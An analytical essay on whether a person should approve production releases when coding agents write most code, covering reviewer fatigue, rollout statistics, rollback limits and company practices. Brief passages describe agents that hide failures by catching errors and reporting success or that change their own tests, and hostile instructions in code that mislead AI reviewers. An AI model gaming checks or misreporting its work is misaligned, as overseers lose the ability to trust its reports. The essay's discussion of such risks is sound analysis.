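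Giving the approver fewer decisions should help too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires a little with each request. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe, because the reviewer reflexively approves a harmful action late in a long series. This result comes from a simulation, not from people, but it agrees with the decline Anthropic measured among its testers.

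This advice seems to conflict with the bundling calculation, in which larger releases are riskier. The conflict is smaller if a team groups changes by purpose. Twenty unrelated changes require twenty separate judgements, but if twenty changes together introduce new delivery charges, the approver can judge them largely by testing whether the charges are right. Grouping changes this way doesn't lower the chance that one of them contains a fault.

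In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, participants who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). This favours naming one person for each release over using a rota or a group address. But Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to a user does not by itself establish meaningful responsibility.

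A team can test whether its approvers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. A release pipeline would have to keep the planted error out of production even if the approver approved it. The paper also recommends choosing overseers who have the expertise to judge the output and who don't benefit from approving it. An engineer whose deadline depends on the release would fail the second condition.

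Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding test for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without an AI system's help. If they couldn't, releases that depended on that work would stop until they could. The formula used for the bundling sum also gives the number of audits needed. If nobody properly understands a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such piece. If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet reported trying the scheme.

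### What a poor inspector can still stop

A release approval can be useful even if the approver understands none of the code. The shop owner knows that a holiday sale starts tonight, that her developer is on a flight, or that the carrier changes its prices on Monday. Any of these is a good reason to wait, and the tests cover none of them. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, which may be right for AI research but is too strong for production releases.

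The approver can also refuse a release that nobody can explain. If she expected a correction to delivery charges and the request lists a change to customer logins, she can ask why that change is there without having to judge the code. The unauthorised overnight release of Cline's package would have looked just as odd to an employee asked to approve it. Asking for a reason takes a few minutes when the release is legitimate, and it puts pressure on whoever prepared the release to have a reason for it.

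No study has measured how many bad releases people stop when they have to start each one themselves, but the evidence on habit suggests they will miss some. Nearly all of Anthropic's testers let through a clearly dangerous command late in a session, although they needed no special knowledge to recognise it. An owner who approves two releases a week will probably notice one she didn't expect, but she is likely to miss it among 60 requests a day on her phone.

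## Automated checks, gradual rollout and rollback as the alternative

If the person who starts a release is likely to miss its faults, a team may do better without that manual step. Continuous deployment replaces it with automated checks, gradual rollout and rollback. Supporters argue that this approach catches faults people can't see, and that waiting for a person makes releases riskier.

### How waiting makes releases larger

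Suppose agents finish ten changes an hour and a person starts a release every two hours, so each release contains 20 changes. If a meeting keeps her away for five hours, the next release contains 50 changes and, at the 2% fault rate assumed earlier, is nearly twice as likely to include a serious fault.

A large release is also harder to repair. If orders start failing after a release with one change, the team knows where to look, but after a release with 50 it has to search for the cause, which may be two changes that work separately but fail together. Octopus Deploy's *Continuous Delivery Office Hours E6* adds that developers have started new work by then and no longer remember the oldest changes well. If only one change is faulty, rolling back the release also withdraws the other 49.

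The best-known evidence comes from DORA's surveys of people who work in software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim compared four ways of approving production changes. According to the study notes *Chapter 7*, software delivery performance was worse where an outside body approved every change, and better where teams used peer review or had no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

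Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's more detailed finding that organisations with external approval took longer to deliver changes, deployed less often and were slower to restore service. External approval did not correlate with the *change fail rate*, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which is based on its 2019 report, says the data supported the explanation that heavyweight approval leads to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often.

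DORA's findings are correlations, and they could arise even if approvals did no harm. DORA itself warns that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. The research also concerned approval by people outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board. DORA instead recommended review by a colleague, recorded on the development platform, and thought this could satisfy separation of duties. A developer who starts her own team's releases within minutes causes little of the delay that DORA measured.

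The surveys also predate coding agents. They are good evidence that slow approval by people far from the work has drawbacks, but they can't show whether a team whose agents produce hundreds of changes a day should stop requiring a person to start each release.

### Knight Capital's missed server

People can also get the deployment itself wrong. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading, lost more than $460 million after a technician missed one server during a deployment. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what happened.

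Knight was updating software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code supported a New York Stock Exchange programme that would begin on 1 August. It reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. From 27 July, staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

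When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg had originally stopped once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function. The server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

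Before the market opened, staff had received 97 automated e-mails mentioning Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made things worse because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have prevented the accident. That is a reason to involve a second person, but a script that compared the code on all eight servers would have found the same mistake in seconds. Approval before the deployment would probably not have helped, because the error happened during installation.

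The regulator also criticised Knight for lacking automatic controls. No software compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions relied on people watching a screen. Installing the code in stages didn't help either, presumably because the exchange's programme had not begun and no orders were using the flag. A gradual rollout provides information only if users or realistic test orders run the new code.

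### What happens in an automatic release

Imagine that the shop has grown into a large retailer with 200 checkout attempts a minute, and that an agent has rewritten part of the checkout. A fully automatic release would go through these steps:

1. The pipeline tests the package. At Stripe, a payments company, the tests for each change would keep one processor busy for 50 days. Stripe runs them on enough machines to finish within 15 minutes.
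2. AI reviewers read the change. In Anthropic's system, several agents look for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. For an automatic release, the retailer would have to let their verdict block the change or allow it to proceed.
3. The pipeline installs the new version on a few machines and sends a random 5% of customers to it. Everyone else stays on the old version.
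4. A program compares the two groups over the same minutes, looking at measurements such as failed orders and response times. Comparing the new version with yesterday's figures could mislead, for example on the first day of a sale.
5. If the new version is worse by more than chance would plausibly explain, the pipeline sends everyone back to the old one. Otherwise it widens the share and repeats the comparison.

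Companies move through these stages at different speeds. Stripe starts with one machine, then moves to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of traffic, with pauses along the way, according to a1engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter*. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) describes a schedule at Vercel that spends six hours at each of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. Amazon starts on one machine and takes most of a week to reach every region.

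An automatic release can take longer than one that a person starts and watches, which can be an advantage. Orosz (2024) explains in *Inside Stripe's Engineering Culture* that an automated rollout can go more slowly because no impatient engineer is waiting to start the next task.

But a slow rollout brings back some of the problem with large releases. If each rollout took 24 hours, a team that released 300 changes a day separately would have about 300 rollouts under way at once. If orders began to fail, the comparison might not show which change was responsible. Orosz notes that two changes released at almost the same time commonly cause problems by interacting. The team can bundle changes, shorten the stages, or put each change behind its own flag and assign customers to the flags independently. Flags separate the effects more clearly, but the team must then keep many more combinations of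 changes working.

### An example with invented counts

At the retailer, 1% of checkout attempts normally fail, mostly because of declined cards. The agent's new version raises this to 4%. When 5% of customers are on the new version, it receives ten checkout attempts a minute.

| Minutes since release | Attempts on the new version | Failures expected at the old rate | Failures seen | Chance of seeing at least that many at the old rate |
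|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 1 in 54 |
| 20 | 200 | 2 | 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | 300 | 3 | 12 | 1 in 16,000 |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of failures when every attempt has the same 1% risk of failing. A pipeline that rolled back after four failures at the ten-minute check would reject about one sound release in 50 on this measurement alone. If the retailer wants that chance to be no more than 1 in 10,000, the pipeline rolls back at the 30-minute check. By then, 12 customers have failed to check out, nine more than would be expected with the old version.

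The number of extra failures is

attempts per minute × share exposed × minutes until the old version is back × increase in the failure rate

or 200 × 0.05 × 30 × 0.03 = 9. The next table shows how the share and the time combine:

| Share of customers exposed | Old version back after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 3.6 | 29 |
| 5% | 3 | 18 | 144 |
| 25% | 15 | 90 | 720 |
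| 100% | 60 | 360 | 2,880 |

A fault that reaches 5% of customers for an hour loses fewer orders than one that reaches everybody for ten minutes. The largest loss comes from a full release in the evening whose fault nobody notices until morning.

Exposing fewer customers makes the fault slower to detect, though. With 1% of customers exposed, the new version gets two attempts a minute and needs two and a half hours to collect 300. With everyone exposed, it collects 300 in 90 seconds, with the same nine extra failures. A small share reduces the losses from this fault only because detection and rollback take time after the evidence is in. If late measurements and switching back add ten minutes in all, the retailer loses 60 more orders at full exposure and three at 5%. Full exposure also leaves no customers on the old version to compare with.

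Gradual rollout works poorly for a small business. If a shop has 40 checkout attempts a day, a new release that receives 5% of them gets two a day, and collecting 300 takes five months. The owner will learn much more from a few trial orders.

Large companies have to deal with false alarms. Stripe checks each stage of a rollout against 55,000 metrics, according to a1engineering. If those metrics were independent and each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, a sound release would set off five or six alarms at every check, on average. A company can require a larger change in a metric before it triggers an alarm, or combine related metrics, but either makes a small fault harder to detect.

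### What companies have measured

Stripe (2023) reported in its annual letter that it had deployed its core payments software 5,978 times in 2022. The system automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments (18%, or about three a day) because they failed to meet Stripe's acceptance criteria. Stripe also reported that its service was available more than 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

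The releases that were rolled back had presumably passed their tests, so the rollbacks show how much testing can miss. An approver who saw only the test results would have had little reason to refuse those releases. However, as paddo notes, Stripe never said how many of the 1,100 rollbacks were false alarms. It also didn't say how many faulty releases stayed live, and availability figures may not reflect a payment that went through for the wrong amount.

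Stripe used to ask engineers to watch charts while their code went live. According to Orosz, it now considers automatic deployments more reliable than those "babysat" by humans. People still do a lot of the work after deployment, and the a1engineering summary says that Stripe's systems call staff an average of 520 times a day to look at possible incidents.

Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes a programme that began in 2023, when the company's own changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers. Slack aimed to detect and fix bad deployments within 10 minutes automatically or 20 minutes manually, before they reached 10% of its machines. It introduced automatic rollbacks in April 2024 and saw a large improvement afterwards. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact had fallen 90% from their peak.

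The 90% figure overstates the effect of automation, because Slack measured from the worst quarter, early in 2024. The figures had also improved in the programme's first quarter, when Slack had done little more than tell its engineers about it. Several other projects were running at the same time. Still, the timing suggests that automatic rollback helped, presumably because it starts sooner than a person could. The Amazon engineer Clare Liguori said in a 2021 interview, quoted in Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, that Amazon's pipeline has usually begun to reverse a bad deployment before the engineer on call has logged in.

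This evidence compares automatic detection and rollback with people watching charts, but doesn't test whether a person should start the release. A team could require a person to start each release and still let software widen the rollout and reverse it, so the evidence supports adding automation more clearly than it supports removing the person.

### AI reviewers in place of human ones

Gradual rollout reveals faults only by exposing some customers to them, so a team that removes human approval needs good checks before the rollout starts. Tests cover only what someone thought to test, but AI reviewers may find other problems, such as a change that breaks code in another file.

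Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives figures from the company's own use of review agents. The agents found issues in 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those that changed fewer than 50. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, a one-line change to a production service looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said they would not have noticed the problem on their own.

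Anthropic sells this product, and a finding that nobody marked as incorrect isn't necessarily correct or important. The figures also leave out the bugs that the agents missed. Clinton estimates that current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This is more useful for judging missed bugs, since it implies that two-thirds would still have reached users. These bugs were a hard sample, because they had all escaped the checks in use at the time. But Anthropic's reviewers can look up past incidents, and if they could do so during the exercise, the estimate is too high. Clinton doesn't describe how the company made it.

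He recommends giving each reviewer a narrow task, so that one can catch what another misses. This probably helps, but agents running on the same model may still make the same mistakes. Anthropic also starts a new reviewer in "shadow mode", where a person has to approve its comments, and tests it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

A study of public repositories is less favourable. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on with those that only people had commented on:

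| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

The study recommends that AI reviewers assist people and that a person approve every merge. But a merge rate doesn't measure quality, because a good reviewer should stop some changes. The causation could also run the other way, since maintainers who want a change are more likely to comment on it and then merge it.

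Chowdhury and colleagues also looked at the AI comments on the 98 pull requests that people had closed. They judged mainly by keywords whether a comment raised an important problem, and found that fewer than a third of the comments did so in 60% of the pull requests. They see this as a reason the changes were abandoned. However, they didn't examine the comments on merged changes, which may have raised important problems just as rarely. The most common "AI reviewer" on the closed pull requests was GitHub's security scanner, which looks for particular kinds of fault and doesn't review a change as a whole. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a current reviewing agent can do.

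### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. He says the purposes of review are to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge through a team and keep its members aware of how the code is changing, and he thinks agents can do all of this at lower cost. They can read the full files, tests and history, propose a fix and run the tests again, while a human reviewer usually reads only the changed lines. He cites research at Microsoft which found that human reviews rarely catch deep logical errors.

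Monperrus then criticises the common arrangement in which agents write code and people must review it. Agents' code looks plausible and passes its tests, so reviewers approve it without real scrutiny, and the review queue grows as the agents get faster. The organisation loses the agents' speed and gains little assurance. He would have a separate agent review each change and call in a person only if that agent is uncertain or the change crosses a risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

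The paper presents no new data. Much of its evidence concerns agents' ability to fix reported bugs. Their success rate on one benchmark rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, and they have improved further since, which strengthens that part of the case. But finding an unreported fault is a different task from fixing a reported one. Monperrus also asserts that the drawbacks of human review now outweigh its benefits, but he doesn't estimate how many defects it still prevents. He calls agent reviews instantaneous, whereas Anthropic's take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 each. Reviewing 300 changes a day would therefore cost $4,500 to $7,500 a day.

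Monperrus discusses several objections to his own proposal. An agent may approve a defect it failed to notice, so he proposes requiring agreement between several agents built on different models, and training them to admit uncertainty. If the same kind of model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own typical security faults, so he would give security review to specialised models. He concedes that no defence fully works against hostile instructions hidden in the code. Another objection is that only people can judge a system's architecture or a change's ethical effects. He replies that routine review rarely considers these matters and that they belong in separate processes.

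Ferris and Bonilla start from the same problem, citing a developer who went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. They agree that teams need other controls when nobody can read everything, but their conclusion is more modest, as they don't consider source review obsolete. Programmers stopped inspecting the output of *compilers*, the programs that translate source code for a machine to run, but Ferris and Bonilla caution that agents are different because they guess at unclear instructions and may change their own tests. They also cite an experiment in which people who used agents understood the code less well and lost most of their early advantage when they had to extend it without an agent. This finding challenges Monperrus's claim that agents can spread knowledge by writing explanations.

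Developers seem to accept his view of the problem more readily than his solution. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Yet when they reviewed such code, 56% inspected the changed lines, 38% relied on automated tests and only 12% used another AI tool. The survey covers habits and opinions, so it doesn't show which method finds more faults.

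Even if Monperrus is right, his argument applies only to merges. A company could let agents review and merge every routine change and still have a person decide when to release the combined result to customers.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores an earlier version of the software but does not undo what the faulty version has already done. Knight could not take back 4 million trades by removing code from its servers. Similarly, if a faulty checkout sends 10,000 confirmation e-mails or pays refunds to the wrong people, the retailer can only apologise, ask for the money back or issue a correcting payment. The blogger paddo advises writing the code for such corrections in advance.

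Database changes can prevent a rollback. Suppose the new checkout stores addresses in a different format and deletes the old column. If orders fail, the retailer can't return to the old version, because that version needs the deleted column. Switching the new code off with a feature flag doesn't help, since it sends customers to the same old code. The retailer should add the new column first, keep both working until it is confident in the new checkout, and delete the old one in a later release. Even then, a rollback might lose information that only the new version recorded.

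The engineering essay *You Can't Have a Rollback Button* points out that a production release can include many commits, and that someone has to consider whether each can safely be reversed before the whole release is rolled back. It recommends off switches for individual features and *rolling forward*, which means releasing a small new change that removes the fault.

If a release exposes a secret, such as a login token printed on a public page, a rollback stops further exposure, but anyone who has copied the token can still use it until the company cancels it. Customers' addresses and medical details can't be cancelled, so a gradual rollout that exposes the details of only 1% of users still does those users permanent harm.

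Mobile apps have no real rollback, because the faulty version is already on people's phones and the company has to persuade them to install another. The company can limit the risk by shipping new features switched off and turning them on gradually from its servers. Websites have a smaller version of the same problem, because copies of a faulty page may remain in browsers and on intermediate servers after the company corrects the original.

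Some harm appears too late for a gradual rollout to detect. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes, according to paddo's summary of the company's April 2026 account. One reduced how much the model reasoned, another discarded some of its reasoning by mistake, and the third was an instruction to be less wordy, which made its code worse. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline. Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts, but paddo objects that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours would not reveal a problem that surfaces only in complaints three weeks later.

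The original shop's wrong delivery charge is another example. Customers on the islands would pay too little, so their orders would go through and more of them might complete their purchases. A program comparing the two versions could rate the new one as better and release it to everybody. The shop would discover the loss when the carrier's invoice arrived. An automated check would have to compare charges with the carrier's prices to catch this, and a team adds such a check only if it has thought of the fault.

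A gradual rollout also protects only against changes that go through it. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage of nearly six hours in November 2025 after a change to database permissions produced a configuration file too large for its software. In October 2025, Microsoft's Azure Front Door service failed for eight and a half hours, although it had a staged rollout and a saved configuration known to work. That same month, two copies of an automated system at Amazon interfered with each other, and one deleted an address record that was in use. In paddo's reading, a change outside the normal code pipeline triggered a software defect in each case.

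Finally, someone may design a harmful change to look healthy. Malicious code can wait until the rollout has reached every customer, or act only on one customer's account. The unauthorised version of Cline's package installed an extra program but otherwise worked as before, so comparing error rates would probably have found nothing wrong. An agent can also hide a fault without any attacker. If it "fixes" a failing checkout by catching the error and reporting success, the measured failure rate falls while orders are lost. The retailer can guard against that by counting something the new code doesn't control, such as payments that reach its bank. Code written to pass those checks too is harder to guard against, particularly if it contains hidden instructions that can also mislead the AI reviewers.

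## What teams have done as agents produce more changes

Among companies whose agents write most of their code, most that have published accounts of their release process still require a person to start the release of some changes. They have dropped the requirement for others, usually because people could no longer keep up.

### How fast the number of changes has grown

Anthropic (2026) reported in October that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day by September. The higher figure appears to be a peak. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September and 30,401 on the busiest day, 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May average. A person who spent one minute reading each change would need 500 hours to read 30,000.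 A merge isn't necessarily a release, though, so these figures don't show how often new code reaches Anthropic's customers.

Vercel said in a June 2026 press release for new agent products that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. The company did not separate production deployments from previews, and it creates a preview for each pull request. An agent that opened ten pull requests and released none would still add at least ten deployments to the count. The figure shows that agents use the platform far more than before, but not that they start half of the production releases.

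Growth on this scale is unusual. A study of roughly 400 companies by DX, which measures developers' productivity, found that AI use rose by 65% but pull requests rose by only about 8% on average. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring live systems, cites the study in *30 to 70 PRs a Day*.

When the number of changes grows, there are too few reviewers to keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta grew by 51% in a year, while the share reviewed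 within 24 hours fell. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

### Requiring a person only for risky changes

Several companies now sort changes by risk and keep human approval for the dangerous ones. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how it did this in a repository that holds its website, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboard. Vercel used to require a person to approve every pull request there, more than 400 a week, and over half of the approvals came without a comment.

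At Vercel, a language model now reads each change and labels it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, stored data, security or infrastructure are high risk and need human review. Changes to styling, tests or documentation, and new features whose flag is off, are low risk, and Vercel's agent approves them. The model must quote lines from the change before it chooses a label, so that it bases the label on the code and not the title. Whatever the label, a person must approve any change to 100 or more files and any change to files with designated owners. If the model fails to give a valid answer, the pull request goes to a human reviewer.

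Under this scheme, the shop's correction to its delivery charge would probably wait for a person because it changes what customers pay, but a new colour for the checkout button would not.

Before the trial began, Vercel decided to stop it if the share of reverted changes or the number of rollbacks rose above three times its usual level, or if the engineers turned against the scheme. None of this happened. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. With so few reverts, the comparison can't show that unreviewed changes are safer. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five. But the result suggests that skipping review did little harm, since Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for the unreviewed changes is unlikely to exceed 0.6%.

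This is a vendor's test of its own product, and engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed. A count of reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed. But one case in Vercel's account counts against relying on people. The only rollback in the trial that involved an incident was of a change that the model had labelled high risk and a human reviewer had approved.

Reviewers had more time for the remaining changes because their average load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. They raised security concerns in 27.2% of reviews, up from 6.3%. The extra time may explain this, but the agent also posts a warning on each high-risk change, so reviewers know where to look.

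Meta's system, called RADAR, uses a longer series of checks. A statistical model first estimates how likely each change is to cause a production incident. To go further, a change written by a person must by default rank among the safest 5%, and one from an automated source with a good record among the safest 50%. A language model then reads the code and must rate its confidence that every part is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. An AI agent's standing instructions for a type of edit, such as removing unused code, qualify only after 60 days without a production incident, and Meta has permanently blocked some that caused one. When a script makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, Meta approves the script once instead of reviewing each result.

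Automated changes that pass these checks merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. This reverses the rule that a person must start a release, because a change goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta's engineers reverted these changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents occurred at a fiftieth of the rate. Most of that gap may come from selection, since RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. Meta also loosened the limit for some sources from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer. However, they give only an overall incident rate, not separate rates for before and after Meta loosened the limit, so this claim can't be confirmed from their figures. They also report that the median time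 to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%.

### Letting an AI system approve

Vercel's model decides whether a change needs a reviewer, but it doesn't check whether the code is correct. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, uses a review agent that does both. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the agent divides each review among several sub-agents. One compares the change with its stated purpose, another looks for logic errors, and a third looks for safety problems. The agent doesn't approve large changes, which gives engineers a reason to submit small ones. It approves just over 19% of all pull requests with no human reviewer.

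In one test on old pull requests, the agent flagged a one-line wording change. The engineers assumed the agent was mistaken, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

Any engineer at Intercom can still ask for a human review. The engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. Intercom consulted its auditors, Schellman, before expanding the scheme, and says they confirmed that the records meet the requirements of SOC 2 and several other standards. This is relevant to whether an auditor would accept an AI system's approval, but the account comes from Intercom, not the auditors.

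Customer.io, which makes software for sending messages to customers, has gone further. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that an AI system approves over 60% of the company's pull requests. The system rates the size of a change first, then the risk of the area it touches, and then considers the tests. Good tests can raise the system's confidence in a large change but can't make the change count as small. The system sends changes beyond its limits to people.

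The median time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes for changes that the system approved. High-risk changes took about a day, longer than before, which Bates considers appropriate. Over three months, more than 500 AI-approved changes caused no production incidents at the company. This record is encouraging but short. After *n* changes without an incident, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.6% for 500 changes. At that rate, a team that merged 100 such changes a day would have about four incidents a week.

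When Anthropic introduced its review agents, it wrote that they would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". But by October 2026, its Claude Code team was using a classifier to decide whether a change needed approval from two people, one person or nobody.

StrongDM, a software company, takes the most extreme position. Its instructions to agents include the rule that code "must not be reviewed by humans", as quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). In the paper's survey, developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't. This doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because teams with the largest backlogs may be the most likely to adopt it.

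### Checking after the merge

A company can also let a change go ahead and have a person review it later. At Anthropic, people review a risk-weighted sample of automated approvals. At Meta, an engineer whose change passes RADAR's checks can merge it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the change also passes a stricter set of checks, Meta skips the later review.

Late review can help a company correct its approval process, but it can't keep a fault from reaching users if the change is already live. For example, if reviewers keep finding that the system approves faulty pricing changes, the company can go back to having people review those changes before release. It takes several faults to reveal such a pattern, so late review suits changes whose faults are easy to undo.

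Some teams also move part of their testing to after the merge. The Claude Code team comes close to this, though it still runs its automated tests beforehand. According to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), new features start behind a flag and go first to Anthropic's employees, then to users who receive the latest version, and later to those on the stable version. Willison says the team releases only the features that employees keep using. The merge therefore needs less scrutiny than if it exposed every customer to the change, because the team makes the release decision later, based on evidence from use.

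### Requirements that fade without a decision

People can also stop exercising control without anyone changing the rule. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that Zup, a Brazilian software company, built for its own developers. The agent has an approval mode, in which the developer confirms every file edit and shell command, and an autonomous mode, in which it works with little interruption. Developers consistently started in approval mode and switched to autonomous mode as they became more confident, without Zup telling them to.

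Pinto and colleagues regard this as healthy. They call the approvals "transitional scaffolds" that helped people start using the agent and could be discarded later. But they give no numbers, so it isn't clear how many developers switched, how soon, or whether those who did had more accidents. The approvals also covered work on a developer's own machine. Zup's experience shows how people can become less willing to confirm each step, but not what happens when a company stops requiring a person to start production releases.

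At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers kept approving changes, but a smaller share of the changes got a written comment. The researchers used the company's own records of 196,212 pull requests:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
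| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests had only a human approval without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Her capacity for careful review seems to have stayed the same, and she approved nearly all the extra pull requests without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still have no comments, but this pattern is what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time.

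Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported that merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The increase could come from a policy of exempting safe changes or from people skipping required reviews.

### The least review time that does no harm

The Claude Code team explicitly aims to reduce human review. Its agents write about 90% of the product's code, and Willison reported in July that Claude Tag merged 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Wang says the team wants people to spend as little time on review as possible without increasing reverts or incidents. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author.

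The team measures how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. It treats the rates of reverts and incidents as limits, because a rise in either means people are spending the time saved on review on repairs instead.

This is a clearer standard than whether a person has read the code, and it lets the team restore human review where removing it causes problems. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These are the team's own figures, and during the same period it also improved its automated checks and Anthropic released new models. The total number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if a team had 20 reverts in 1,000 merges, then doubled its merges and cut its revert rate by 40%, it would have 24 reverts.

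The limits work less well for rare, serious failures. Suppose a team has one serious incident a quarter on average. Even if nothing has changed, it has about a 26% chance of two or more in any quarter, so a bad quarter is weak evidence that the team has cut review too far. By the time the evidence is strong, customers may have suffered several more incidents. Faults that stay hidden, such as a delivery charge that is too low, don't raise the incident rate at all.

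Letting the author count as the one person involved also removes separation of duties for those changes. Someone who asked an agent for a feature has a view of what it should do, but also has a reason to want it released.

### What happened to failures

Intercom says that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. At Honeycomb, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Its incidents also rose, from an average of about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second.

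Honeycomb doesn't let AI systems approve pull requests, so a person approves every change. Incidents still rose roughly in line with the number of changes, though there might have been more without human approval. The contrast with Intercom doesn't show that Intercom's policy is better, because Intercom measured downtime and Honeycomb counted incidents. A company can have more incidents but less downtime if it ends each one sooner. Honeycomb reports no catastrophic failure caused by AI, which it credits to feature flags, limited permissions and barriers between parts of its system. It also says that the extra incidents put real strain on the teams that handled them.

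Intercom's other comparison shows a more dramatic difference. Its engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, but 5.39% of those written by people. This is weak evidence about AI approval because it compares authors, not approvers. Honeycomb also points out that if AI handles more of the easy changes, people are left with the hard ones, and their revert rate rises even if their work is as good as before. Intercom adds that product code caused fewer than half of its largest outages, which limits what any kind of code review could achieve.

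The study by He and colleagues is more independent, because no employee of the company took part in the analysis. It found no rise in the share of reverts as human review declined, and no sign that AI-written changes needed extra fixes. The researchers count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on incidents or long-term upkeep. The company introduced automatic approval only late in the study, so for most of the period the results describe people approving changes with less scrutiny, not AI systems approving them alone. The unnamed company closely resembles Intercom, which also makes customer-support software and had the same goal of doubling output in a year, so the two accounts may not be separate evidence.

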